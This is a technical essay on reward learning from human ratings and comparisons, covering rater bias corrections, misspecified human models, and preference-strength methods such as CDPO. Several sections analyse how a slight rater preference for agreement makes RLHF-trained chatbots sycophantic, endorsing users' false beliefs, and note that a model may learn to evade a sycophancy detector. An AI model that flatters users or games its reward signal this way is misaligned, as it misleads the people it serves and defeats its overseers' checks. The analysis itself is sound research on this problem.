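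The simplest correction is to subtract each rater's average, which assumes that all raters saw equally good answers. In the first table the lenient rater's average is 0.63 and the severe rater's is 0.47, a difference of only 0.16 although their offsets differ by 0.4. Subtracting these averages restores the right order but leaves a gap of 0.11 instead of 0.30. The subtraction would shrink the gap by the same amount even if neither rater had any bias. This may help explain why John Langford, programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, found that normalising reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful", as quoted by Wang and Shah.

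A better method estimates the offsets and the qualities together. In the example, it compares A and B within each rater's scores and recovers the gap of 0.30. The method needs raters to overlap, because their standards are comparable only if shared items connect them well enough (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015, *Calibration with confidence*). If the severe rater had seen only A and the lenient one only B, no amount of data could separate the raters' standards from the quality of the answers. Even with the overlap in the table, the 200 ratings determine the gap only as precisely as 72 evenly divided ratings would.

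On a short scale, an offset can't simply add to the rating, because ratings stop at both ends. Many-facet Rasch models, a standard tool in educational testing, apply the rater's severity to the odds of each rating instead. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses the following form for ratings from 1 to 5:

ln( P(rating c + 1) / P(rating c) ) = θ − ρ − δ − s_c

Here θ is the quality of the text, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the aspect under review, and s_c is the difficulty of moving from c to c + 1. Raising a rater's severity by 0.7 halves the odds that the rater gives a 5 rather than a 4.

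*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that such models usually assume a rater is equally severe towards everyone and doesn't change while rating. Language models can violate the second assumption. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), most of those tested became less likely to rate comments as hateful when the survey questions came in reverse order. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the possibility that human standards also drift with working conditions, which a fixed offset can't correct for.

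Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates both an offset and a stretch for each rater. The main test uses PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 people, the method fits a straight line from a shared reward model's output to that person's scores. A line based on few ratings is unreliable, so the method moves it towards the line of the average rater. The person's own line gets a weight of

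(variance between raters) / (variance between raters + sampling variance of this person's estimate)

The typical error in predicting a person's other scores fell 8.6%, from 25.5 points with one line for everybody to 23.3 with a separate, adjusted line for each person. Separate lines without the adjustment gave 23.7. Most of the gain came from the offsets. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for correcting only the stretches. When Raj used earlier ratings to predict later ones, the gain was still 7.6%, which suggests that people's scales were fairly stable. The method requires a record of who gave each rating and at least five ratings per person. With about three, it does worse than one line for everybody.

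If the developer applies these corrections only after training, the reward model's accuracy on comparisons stays the same (68.3% on PRISM), because a positive stretch and an offset can't change which of two answers scores higher. The corrections can still change the policy, because common training algorithms use the size of the rewards as well as their order. In Raj's test of one such algorithm, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy had moved a certain distance from the original model, but the corrected reward did not. Raj also relabelled the comparisons with the corrected rewards and trained new policies on them, which raised accuracy on unseen raters by 9 points for one language model and 13 for another. But the uncorrected rewards would have given almost every pair the same label, so the improvement probably comes from the relabelling itself, unless the new training also used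 the size of the gaps between rewards.

Correcting for severity may make little difference to a ranking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested whether the correction changes which language models look best at marking essays. Several neighbouring models swapped places, but randomly shuffled corrections changed the ranking more.

A learner can also correct pooled ratings without estimating offsets, by adjusting them towards each rater's ranking of the items. Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, simulated this for 6,538 conference papers. The adjustment reduced the typical error from 0.85 to 0.75 when reviewers' offsets varied between −2 and 2, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.61 when there were no offsets. The simulation favours the method because reviewers' biases affect only their scores, while their rankings follow the papers' true quality with some noise.

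## Bias that makes a worse answer look better

The corrections for lenient and harsh raters work because a rater's offset is the same for every answer. They can't remove a bias that depends on the answer and that all raters share. If every rater adds 0.2 to answers that flatter the user, comparing raters won't reveal the bias, and flattering answers can rank above better ones.

### The model that Ji and colleagues set aside

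The simplest way to describe such a bias is to add it to the true reward:

rating = r + Δ + noise

Ji and colleagues attribute this model to *The Accuracy of Subjects in a Quality Experiment* (Janowski and Pinson, 2015), a study of how people rate videos on a five-point scale. When people in such experiments rated the same videos again, no one exactly repeated their earlier scores, and the random part of a score spanned about half the scale.

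According to *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis*, Δ in the original model is a constant shift for each rater, which Janowski and Pinson recommend subtracting. Ji and colleagues write the model with a separate Δ for every prompt and answer, even though they describe only one rater. Only a Δ that varies between answers can make a worse answer look better to that rater.

They reject the additive model partly because, if Δ is large enough, the best answer no longer has the highest average rating, and no amount of data will lead the learner to it. They also say that real-world bias should not stop a person from identifying the best answer on average, and they replace the model with the order-preserving function h(r).

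The first half of this argument correctly explains why the problem is unpleasant, but that is no reason to think it doesn't occur. Ji and colleagues give no evidence for the second half, and psychologists know of clear exceptions. In the Linda problem, people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely than the first.

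Besides reversals, the replacement rules out any difference in average rating between two equally good answers, because h depends only on r. Raters violate the model if they give even slightly higher ratings to the longer or more flattering of two equally good answers.

### The loss that more data cannot remove

Suppose that average ratings settle on r + Δ, and that people who compare answers apply the BTL formula to r + Δ as well. With unlimited data and good coverage, both learners then choose the answer with the highest value of r + Δ. Call it â, and call the truly best answer a*. Since â has the highest biased reward,

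r(â) + Δ(â) ≥ r(a*) + Δ(a*)

and therefore

r(a*) − r(â) ≤ Δ(â) − Δ(a*)

With unlimited data, the loss on a prompt is at most the range of Δ, the difference between its largest and smallest values among the answers to that prompt. With limited data, LCB's usual bound of twice the penalty on the best answer is added to this range. Only the added term shrinks as ratings accumulate.

No other learner can avoid this problem entirely. For example, A could be worth 0.6 and B 0.4, with biases of −0.1 and +0.1, or both the rewards and the biases could be swapped. In both cases, each answer has an average rating of 0.5 and wins half of the comparisons. Any learner picks the worse answer at least half of the time in one of these cases, so its expected loss there is at least 0.1, half the range of the bias.

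In this example, the better answer is worth 0.6 and the worse one 0.5, but raters add 0.2 to the worse one, so it appears to be worth 0.7. The table gives the chance that the learner picks the worse answer with finite data, when both answers get the same number of ratings with noise of 0.5. One comparison column uses the BTL model with τ = 1, and the other uses Thurstone's model with the same noise as the ratings.

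| Judgements | Ratings | Comparisons, BTL | Comparisons, same noise as ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 74% | 62% | 76% |
| 400 | 98% | 84% | 99% |
| 4,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A wrong choice incurs a loss of 0.1, so the expected loss from ratings rises from 0.074 to 0.1 as data accumulate. A learner that ignored the data and tossed a coin would have an expected loss of only 0.05.

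Under the BTL model with τ = 1, comparisons lead to the wrong answer more slowly than ratings do, but this doesn't protect against bias. Comparisons are noisier in this case, and noise delays right conclusions as much as wrong ones. When both kinds of feedback are equally noisy, comparisons lead to the wrong answer with slightly fewer labels, for the same reason that they need fewer labels when people are unbiased.

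### Small errors in the model of people

The additive bias is one way a learner's model of people can be wrong. A more general result would show how far off the learned reward can be when people behave almost as the learner assumes. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two such results for learning from demonstrations, in which the learner watches people act and infers what they want. The paper measures the error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between real and assumed behaviour, which is zero when the two are identical.

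Their negative result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any dataset and any assumed model of human behaviour, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward parameters exceeds half of its largest possible value.

The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. When actions are continuous, these are such a tiny part of all possible actions that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, but the learner's data includes only those actions. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the bias has to fit the dataset. The construction also doesn't carry over to comparisons, because people have only two options and a small change in their behaviour can only slightly change how often they choose each.

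The positive result requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards, by at least a constant c, as a function of the reward parameters. Roughly, raising the reward of chocolate must never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

In the example above, the learner assumes that people compare 0.6 with 0.5 and choose the better answer 52.5% of the time. They actually compare 0.6 with 0.7 and choose the better answer 47.5% of the time. The KL divergence between these two choice distributions is 0.005. For the BTL model, c is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p), which is called γ in the bounds for pessimistic MLE. It is about 0.18 if true gaps are at most 1 and the bias adds at most 0.2. The theorem then limits the error in the fitted gap to 0.24, compared with an actual error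 of 0.2.

So the bound holds and is nearly tight, but the learner picks the wrong answer because the true gap is only 0.1. A guarantee about the reward prevents wrong choices only where the gap between answers is larger than the error. Because the theorem bounds the squared error, halving the possible error requires a model with a quarter of the KL divergence.

Hong and colleagues deliberately examine only errors in the learned reward, since a new environment could magnify even small ones. In their experiments with grid worlds and a simulated lunar lander, small errors in the model of the person did not cause large errors in the reward. This held for simulated biases and for a bias they derived from real demonstrations.

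A wrong model of a person's irrationality can distort the inferred reward more than the irrationality itself does. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various irrationalities and inferred their rewards in two ways, first using the correct type of irrationality and then assuming that people choose better options more often but with some noise. The wrong assumption made the inferences worse by far more than differences between the types did. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they don't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes the person has foresight infers that the nearby reward is about as good as the larger one.

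### How common and how strong the bias is

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to express the harm from misleading comparisons through three numbers. A share α of prompts is "hard", people's choices on those prompts are tilted by ε away from 50:50, and confusing the two candidate reward functions costs γ on average. (This γ has nothing to do with the one above.) The main theorem says that for any learner with n queries, the expected loss in the worse of two worlds is at least

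(γ/4) e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε artanh(2ε)

If 5% of prompts are hard and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.4% of γ after 1,000 queries and less than a billionth of γ after 5,000. Because the bound shrinks exponentially toward zero, it doesn't show a permanent gap, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins".

The setup has two possible worlds. A is the better answer to hard prompts in the first, and B is the better answer in the second. According to the paper's rule, people choose the better answer with probability 1/2 + ε in the first world and 1/2 − ε in the second. With ε = 0.1, they choose A 60% of the time in the first world. In the second they choose B 40% of the time, so they again choose A 60% of the time. Because the labels follow the same distribution in both worlds, a learner can't tell the worlds apart, however many queries it makes. If a mistake adds a loss of γ in either world,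 the learner's expected loss in one of them is always at least γ/2.

The proof instead assumes that people choose A 60% of the time in the first world and 40% in the second, so they favour the better answer in both. Their choices don't systematically mislead the learner, and the theorem describes how long it takes to overcome ordinary noise.

The choice of rule also affects the proposed remedy. Gaikwad gives the learner a "calibration oracle" that flags hard prompts and lets it take a majority vote on them. For the numbers above, about 2,300 queries should then reduce the expected loss to a tenth of γ. This fails under the paper's stated rule, because knowing that a prompt is hard doesn't tell the learner whether the majority is right. Under the rule in the proof, the flag is redundant, because the lower bound already covers learners that know both candidate worlds and therefore which prompts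 are hard. A useful oracle would have to reveal the direction of the bias as well as its location.

Gaikwad presents the article as a working paper, and its empirical section describes simulations without reporting results. The additive model gives a simpler answer to the article's question. If the bias reverses the order on a share α of prompts and each mistake causes a loss of G, the permanent loss is αG. If it reverses the order on 5% of prompts and each mistake causes a loss of 0.1, the permanent loss is 0.005.

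### From a slight preference for agreement to a sycophantic model

Chatbot training can turn a slight bias into a large change in behaviour, so an average loss of 0.005 may not be harmless. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* follows one bias through the whole process, using prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. It divides the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it.

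The paper measures the bias in comparisons as the average of ln(p/(1 − p)) over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, where p is the share of people who prefer the agreeing one. If people's choices fit the BTL model, this equals the average fitted reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. When 55% of people prefer the agreeing answer in every pair, the reward gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

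The next stage trains the chatbot to earn a high reward without moving too far from the base model, the version before this training. It maximises

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the base model

where λ is the KL weight. The best policy multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers another,

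new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(gap/λ)

Suppose the base model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 4. With a gap of 0.20 and λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 7.4, so the model then agrees 65% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| People who prefer the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Agreement at λ = 1 | Agreement at λ = 0.1 | Agreement at λ = 0.05 |
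|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 21% | 27% | 36% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 23% | 65% | 93% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 27% | 94% | 99.9% |

As λ approaches zero, the model always agrees, as a bandit learner with unlimited data would. The KL penalty therefore limits the damage from bias, but it limits improvements from accurate feedback in the same way. A confident base model also limits the damage. If it agrees only 1% of the time, training with a gap of 0.20 and λ = 0.1 raises this to 7%.

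Some developers skip this training and instead draw N answers from the base model, returning the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards then matters, not the size of the gap between them. In the two-reward example, the chatbot agrees whenever at least one of the N answers agrees, which happens 89% of the time with ten answers. A 51% majority therefore does as much harm as a 99% majority, provided the reward model has enough data to learn it.

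When rewards vary within each group, optimisation increases agreement if and only if the average of e^(reward/λ) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. This amounts to comparing average rewards when optimisation is weak (large λ), but when it is strong, a few answers with very high rewards can determine whether agreement increases.

Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 10% have a reward of 3. The average reward is then 1 for correcting answers and 0.3 for agreeing ones. With λ = 2, training reduces agreement from 20% to 17%. With λ = 0.5, it raises agreement to 58%, because it strongly favors the few agreeing answers with a reward of 3. A developer who checks only the average reward, or only the early stages of training, would miss this increase.

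### The same formula for ratings

This second half of the analysis takes the reward as given, so it applies equally to a reward learned from ratings. Under the additive model, average ratings give

gap = (difference in average true reward) + (difference in average Δ)

with both differences taken as agreeing minus correcting. The bias multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(difference in Δ/λ), on top of whatever the true rewards would do. For comparisons, the fitted gap is the same sum divided by τ, so the two methods have the same effect if the developer also divides λ by τ.

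Suppose that, in the earlier example, the answer worth 0.6 is the correction, the answer worth 0.5 is the agreement, and there is a bias of 0.2 towards agreement. Training with λ = 0.1 would lower agreement from 20% to 8% without the bias, but raises it to 40% with the bias.

Other shared biases pass through the same steps. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a hypothetical example where distress affects a fifth of judgements and shifts them 15 percentage points towards one type of answer. The overall preference for that type rises from 50% to 53%, and the reward gap becomes 0.12. With λ = 0.1, this would multiply the odds of such an answer by 3.3. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shift, and it adds little precision if their errors are correlated. For example, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide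 as much information as 48 independent raters.

### What the sycophancy experiments measured

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tests how often real reward models favour agreement. Its prompts are factual questions where the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, the paper compares 64 answers generated with instructions to agree with 64 generated with instructions to correct the user. It scores them with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

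They then split the prompts into those where the reward favoured agreement and those where it favoured correction, and returned the best of N answers from another model. As N grew, the returned answers agreed more often in the first group and less often in the second, as the theory predicts. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

This is good evidence for the step from reward to behaviour, but weaker evidence for the step from human bias to reward. A reward model may score a false answer higher because raters like agreement, but also because it cannot identify the right answer. The instructions could also have changed the style of the answers. If the agreeing answers sounded more encouraging or hedged less, the reward models may have scored them higher for their style, as the paper acknowledges. And on most prompts these reward models scored the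 correction higher, so training on human comparisons did not make them reward agreement in general.

The paper conjectures that the bias will be stronger when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. A developer could test this by giving the same pairs of answers to independent raters.

### When choices don't fit the BTL model

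Counting how often people prefer agreeing answers can mislead about whether the reward favours agreement. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with correcting answers, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. But the bad ones have log-odds of −4.6, which brings the average log-odds across all agreeing answers down to −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

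The bias statistic is correct in this case, but it can fail when no set of rewards reproduces people's choices. The paper constructs an example with two agreeing answers, a and b, and two correcting answers, c and d. People's preferences form a cycle: they prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. The statistic is +0.32, which suggests a bias towards agreement, but the best BTL fit puts agreeing answers 0.07 below correcting ones. Most of the statistic's positive value comes from the pair b and d, where the fitted model predicts 58% instead of 98%.

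A further theorem limits how far this can go. The fitted gap is at least

statistic − (average error) / (δ(1 − δ))

where the average error is the mean difference between the real and fitted choice probabilities over pairs of agreeing and correcting answers, and all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.3 and an average error of two percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.095, so a 55:45 preference still guarantees a reward that favours agreement. In the cyclic example the term is 8.8, and the theorem says nothing useful.

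### Subtracting the bias

The paper also derives a correction. During training, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is

λ × ln(average of e^(reward/λ) for agreeing answers / the same average for correcting answers)

or zero if this is negative. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base model, the result is the one closest to the policy that training would otherwise produce. With a 55:45 preference in every pair, the penalty is 0.20, and agreement stays at 20%.

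The formula's penalty keeps agreement from increasing, but it can leave some of the bias uncorrected. When the correction is worth 0.6 and the agreement is worth 0.5 but appears to be worth 0.7, the penalty is 0.1, which is half of the bias. Agreement stays at 20%, whereas accurate feedback would have reduced it to 8%. To reach 8%, the developer would have to know the size of the bias.

Even the modest version needs a way to tell which user beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. Endorsement can be implicit, and a model in training may learn to endorse beliefs in ways the detector misses. The paper does not test the penalty. It cites an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when the chatbot returned the best of N answers.

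*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) changes the weight of the comparisons instead. It uses the BTL model with a parameter β (1/τ in the earlier notation) and gives each comparison its own β. A language model estimates how likely it is that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned. The higher this estimate, the closer β is to zero and the less that comparison affects the fit.

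They tested the method on two collections of questions designed to trigger such biases. Each question had a correct answer and a typical biased one. They simulated all the annotators, who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The researchers trained a reward model on these preferences, used it to fine-tune a chatbot, and counted the chatbot's correct answers to new questions. The table shows the results for the larger collection.

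| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The chatbot answered 42.4% correctly before fine-tuning, so it improved even though most of the labels were wrong. On the smaller collection the adjusted method reached 49.2%, compared with about 10% for fixed values of β, but this test had only 21 questions. Performance on an unrelated test of truthfulness hardly changed.

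Every fixed β failed because it weights all labels equally, so it can change the size of the gap between the fitted rewards but not its sign. When the fitted rewards of two answers are equal, each comparison pushes them apart in proportion to its β. With three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if the β of its label is more than three times the β of the others. With five biased labels per correct one, the ratio has to exceed five, so the judge has to separate the two kinds of label more sharply.

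The judge thus provides the information that the labels lack. The share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised with over 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types on which its accuracy was close to chance.

Horter and colleagues' method used some privileged information about the bias, although they describe it as working without any. On the larger collection, they used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to find where the judge's verdicts pointed the wrong way, then reversed those verdicts. They also tuned the method on validation data with known correct answers. Because every training pair consisted of a correct answer and a biased one, a judge that could identify the more biased answer could also identify the correct one. The main comparison includes no reward model trained on the judge's verdicts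 alone, so it doesn't show how much the human-style labels contributed.

### What outside information can do

Every method that worked in these examples used something besides ratings and comparisons. The additive model shows why this is necessary. If we replace each answer's reward r with r + d and its bias Δ with Δ − d, where d can be any number and can differ between answers, the sum of reward and bias stays the same. People would therefore give the same ratings and make the same choices, so no dataset of ratings and comparisons, however large, can distinguish the two explanations.

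Li and colleagues can handle differences between raters with a convention, such as requiring the raters' biases to average zero. A similar convention doesn't help when the bias depends on the answer. Biases of −0.1 on the better answer and +0.1 on the worse one average zero, but they still make the worse answer look better whenever the true gap is smaller than 0.2.

Collecting both ratings and comparisons doesn't solve the problem either. If both have the same bias, they agree and are both wrong. If they disagree by more than noise can explain, at least one is biased or distorted, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

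A developer can use questions with known answers to distinguish bias from true reward. Suppose there are 100 factual questions, each with an agreeing and a correcting answer whose true rewards are known. One rating of each answer, with noise of 0.5, gives an estimate of the average bias towards agreement with a standard error of 0.07. With comparisons under the BTL model at τ = 1, the same precision takes about 800 judgements. The developer can then subtract the estimate from the learned reward of every agreeing answer, after which the permanent loss is at most the range of the remaining bias.

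In the example with values of 0.6 and 0.7, subtracting any estimate of the bias above 0.1 restores the right order, so the estimate can be rough. But an overestimate can cause errors on other prompts, where the agreeing answer is better. If the true bias is 0.2 and the developer subtracts 0.3, the learner rejects agreeing answers that are better by less than 0.1.

This approach assumes that people are equally biased on questions with known answers and on questions without them, which are the ones that matter most to the developer. This assumption is doubtful for sycophancy, because raters who can look up the facts have less reason to be swayed by a confident endorsement of the user's view.

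A limit on the size of the bias is useful even when the bias can't be measured. If the developer has good reason to believe that the range of Δ is at most 0.2, they can conclude that one answer is better than another when its average rating is more than 0.2 higher, after allowing for noise. For smaller differences the order remains unknown, and the developer can keep the base model's behaviour or pay an expert to check those answers.

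## When the size of a preference matters as well as its direction

With unlimited data, an order-preserving bias does no harm if the learner can choose the best answer to each prompt separately. A language model can't quite do this, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt, and a change that improves one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 test examples while training a chatbot on comparisons. The model fitted 27% of them worse than it had before training, although its overall fit improved. One model may therefore be better than another on some prompts and worse on others. To choose between them, a developer has to know the sizes of these differences, which an order-preserving bias distorts.

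Suppose two prompts are equally common and the developer has to choose between two models. Model A's answers are worth 0.9 and 0.1, and model B's are worth 0.6 and 0.5. B is better on average, by 0.55 to 0.50. If the average rating of each answer is the square of its value, A averages 0.41 and B averages 0.305, so the developer picks A. The table shows what each kind of feedback implies when there is plenty of data.

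| Feedback | A's lead on prompt 1 | B's lead on prompt 2 | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased ratings | 0.30 | 0.40 | B |
| Ratings biased by h(r) = r² | 0.45 | 0.24 | A |
| Number of prompts won | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| BTL fit, people compare true rewards | 0.30 (A wins 57.4%) | 0.40 (B wins 59.9%) | B |
| BTL fit, people compare h(r) | 0.45 (A wins 61.1%) | 0.24 (B wins 56.0%) | A |

If the developer could combine A's first answer with B's second, the average reward would be 0.70, and squaring the rewards wouldn't change that choice. The bias does harm only because the developer can't combine them. Comparisons avoid the harm if people compare true rewards, but not if they compare the biased rewards h(r), as in Ji and colleagues' biased model. The bias doesn't affect win counts, but they can't separate A from B because each wins once.

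The loss in this example is 0.05, and more data doesn't reduce it. If ratings are the square of the reward r, the loss can reach 0.25. For rewards between 0 and 1, r² stays within 1/8 of r − 1/8. Squaring is therefore equivalent to subtracting 1/8, which is harmless, and adding a bias that varies between −1/8 and 1/8. The loss can't exceed the range of that bias, which is 1/4. Suppose one model gets a reward of 1 on just over a quarter of prompts and 0 on the rest, while another gets 0.5 on every prompt. The first model has a slightly higher average rating but only about half the average reward, so choosing it gives a loss close to the limit. Only biases of the form h(r) = ar + c with a > 0 are harmless for every possible pair of models.

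Squaring the rewards does less damage when the limit on the model is softer. Suppose a single model can give any of the four answers, starts by giving the two answers to each prompt equally often, and trains with a KL weight of 0.3. With true rewards, it learns to give the answer worth 0.9 to the first prompt 73% of the time and the answer worth 0.5 to the second 79% of the time. With squared rewards, they become 82% and 69%. The total KL divergence from the base model is almost the same, but more of it comes from the first prompt, where switching to the better answer adds less true reward. The average true reward falls only from 0.618 to 0.611.

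### What a list of winners leaves out

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model from data that records only which answer in each pair is better. In their proof, one model answers the first of two prompts better, and the other model answers the second better. Two developers agree on which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Both developers would produce the same data, so the algorithm would choose the same model for both, which would be the wrong choice for one of them.

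The same thing happens in the example if B's second answer is worth 0.3 instead of 0.5. B's average is then 0.45, which makes A the better model, but each model still wins one prompt. A rule that picks A loses 0.05 in the original case, and a rule that picks B loses 0.05 in the new one. Choosing by coin toss loses 0.025 on average in both cases.

The theorem assumes that the better answer wins every time, so repeating a comparison adds no information. It doesn't rule out inferring the sizes of preferences from how often people choose each answer when those choices vary. If choices follow the BTL model with true rewards, their frequencies distinguish the two cases, because B's second answer wins 59.9% of its comparisons when it is worth 0.5 and 55.0% when it is worth 0.3. Whitfill and Slocum's abstract extends the impossibility to all algorithms that use only comparisons, which is more than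 the theorem proves.

### Reading sizes from choice frequencies

They argue separately against using the BTL model for this purpose. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice might both win nearly 100% of comparisons. The BTL model would then assign the two improvements the same size, although the second matters far more. This objection is sound because a choice frequency measures the gap only relative to the noise τ, which may be much smaller for spelling mistakes than for medical ones.

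Whitfill and Slocum also point out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which is too few to measure a frequency. But a reward model can pool similar pairs, and the guarantee for pessimistic MLE doesn't require repeated comparisons. The practical problem is the amount of data. In the example, about 120 comparisons are enough to find the better answer to the first prompt with 95% probability, and about 70 for the second. Finding the better model with the same probability takes about 2,200 comparisons of each pair, because the learner has to distinguish a gap of 0.3 from a gap of 0.4.

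Their third argument is that the BTL model implies a logistic (bell-like) distribution of preference strengths, while the strengths people report are more sharply peaked. This isn't a valid test, because the BTL model describes the noise when people judge the same pair repeatedly. The distribution of strengths across different pairs also depends on how much the items in each pair differ in quality, and the model makes no assumption about those differences.

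It may be possible to learn rewards without knowing the shape of the noise in people's choices. A link function describes this noise by turning the gap between two answers' rewards into the probability that people choose the better answer. In the BTL model, it is the logistic function. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) leaves the link unknown but assumes it is the same for all prompts. If there are at least three answers and the gaps between them vary enough, choice frequencies still determine the gaps up to a common scale.

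This works because reward gaps add up. Suppose people choose X over Y 60% of the time, Y over Z 60% of the time, and X over Z 69% of the time. The gap between X and Z is the sum of two equal gaps, so a 69% preference means twice the gap of a 60% preference, whatever the link function is. The overall scale of the rewards doesn't matter for choosing between models, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the order of their averages unchanged.

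Kallus's result covers people whose choices depend on the gap in true reward. If people compare h(r) instead, the method recovers gaps in h(r), which are 0.45 and 0.24 in the example, and picks A. Squaring the reward enlarges some gaps and shrinks others of the same size. No function of the true gap alone can do that, so an unknown link function can't account for the bias that Ji and colleagues study.

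### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask people how strong their preferences are. They measure this in money rather than on an ordinary rating scale, because a 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as a 1. For each pair of answers, annotators chose the better one and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other.

The resulting dataset contains more than 25,000 judgements of answers from Chatbot Arena and an earlier Anthropic dataset. Some of the five annotators were undergraduates, and the others were freelancers who had labelled chatbot answers before. They earned about $15 an hour and said that stating an amount took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. They did not have to pay the amounts they stated, and in part of the data they measured improvements against a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money.

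In one example, someone asked for common data structures. One answer gave a list, and the other was only a spreadsheet error code. The annotator valued the list 6.34 higher than the error code. In another example, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal, and the annotator valued it 0.13 higher.

The learner chooses the rewards whose gaps match the stated amounts with the least squared error. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data on every pair, a developer who maximises these rewards always gets the best available model. The proof assumes that each stated amount equals the true reward gap and that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much they have already spent.

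They tested this with CDPO, a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that trains on the stated amounts. DPO trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. CDPO gave more weight to the model the annotator preferred, or to either model if the annotator was indifferent, in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that only CDPO was right in 32 of them, only DPO was right in 4, and the annotator was indifferent in the other 12.

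In the second experiment, a reward model supplied the labels, and its scores served as the true rewards. CDPO learned from the exact gaps in reward, while DPO learned only which option won. CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. The labels had no noise or bias, so the result shows how useful preference strengths can be when people report them perfectly.

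The third experiment used the human data to train a chatbot based on Mistral-7B, a small open language model. For the importance-weighted figures, another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged how much each improvement mattered.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with annotators' choices | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Agreement, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Agreement, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
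| Agreement where the better answer had better content | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreement where the better answer had better style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on improvements that mattered more and worse on matters of style, which fits the theory. But both methods agreed with annotators about as often as guessing would, so neither seems to have learned much about which answers people prefer. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model, CDPO reached 65% agreement and DPO 50%. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. The two methods were about equal on tests of knowledge and truthfulness.

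Graded comparisons can also record the strength of a preference, for example by letting people call an answer "slightly better" or "much better". Earlier methods set by hand how large a gap each grade stands for. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) learns these gaps from the data and reports results as good or better. People don't have to give numbers, but the estimated gaps depend on the model's assumptions about noise.

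### When the stated amounts are biased

Whitfill and Slocum's guarantee fails if the amounts people would pay contain the same bias as ratings. Suppose people value an improvement by the difference in h(r), with h(r) = r², rather than the difference in r. They would then pay 0.45 for A's better answer to the first prompt and 0.24 for B's better answer to the second, so the learner would wrongly pick A.

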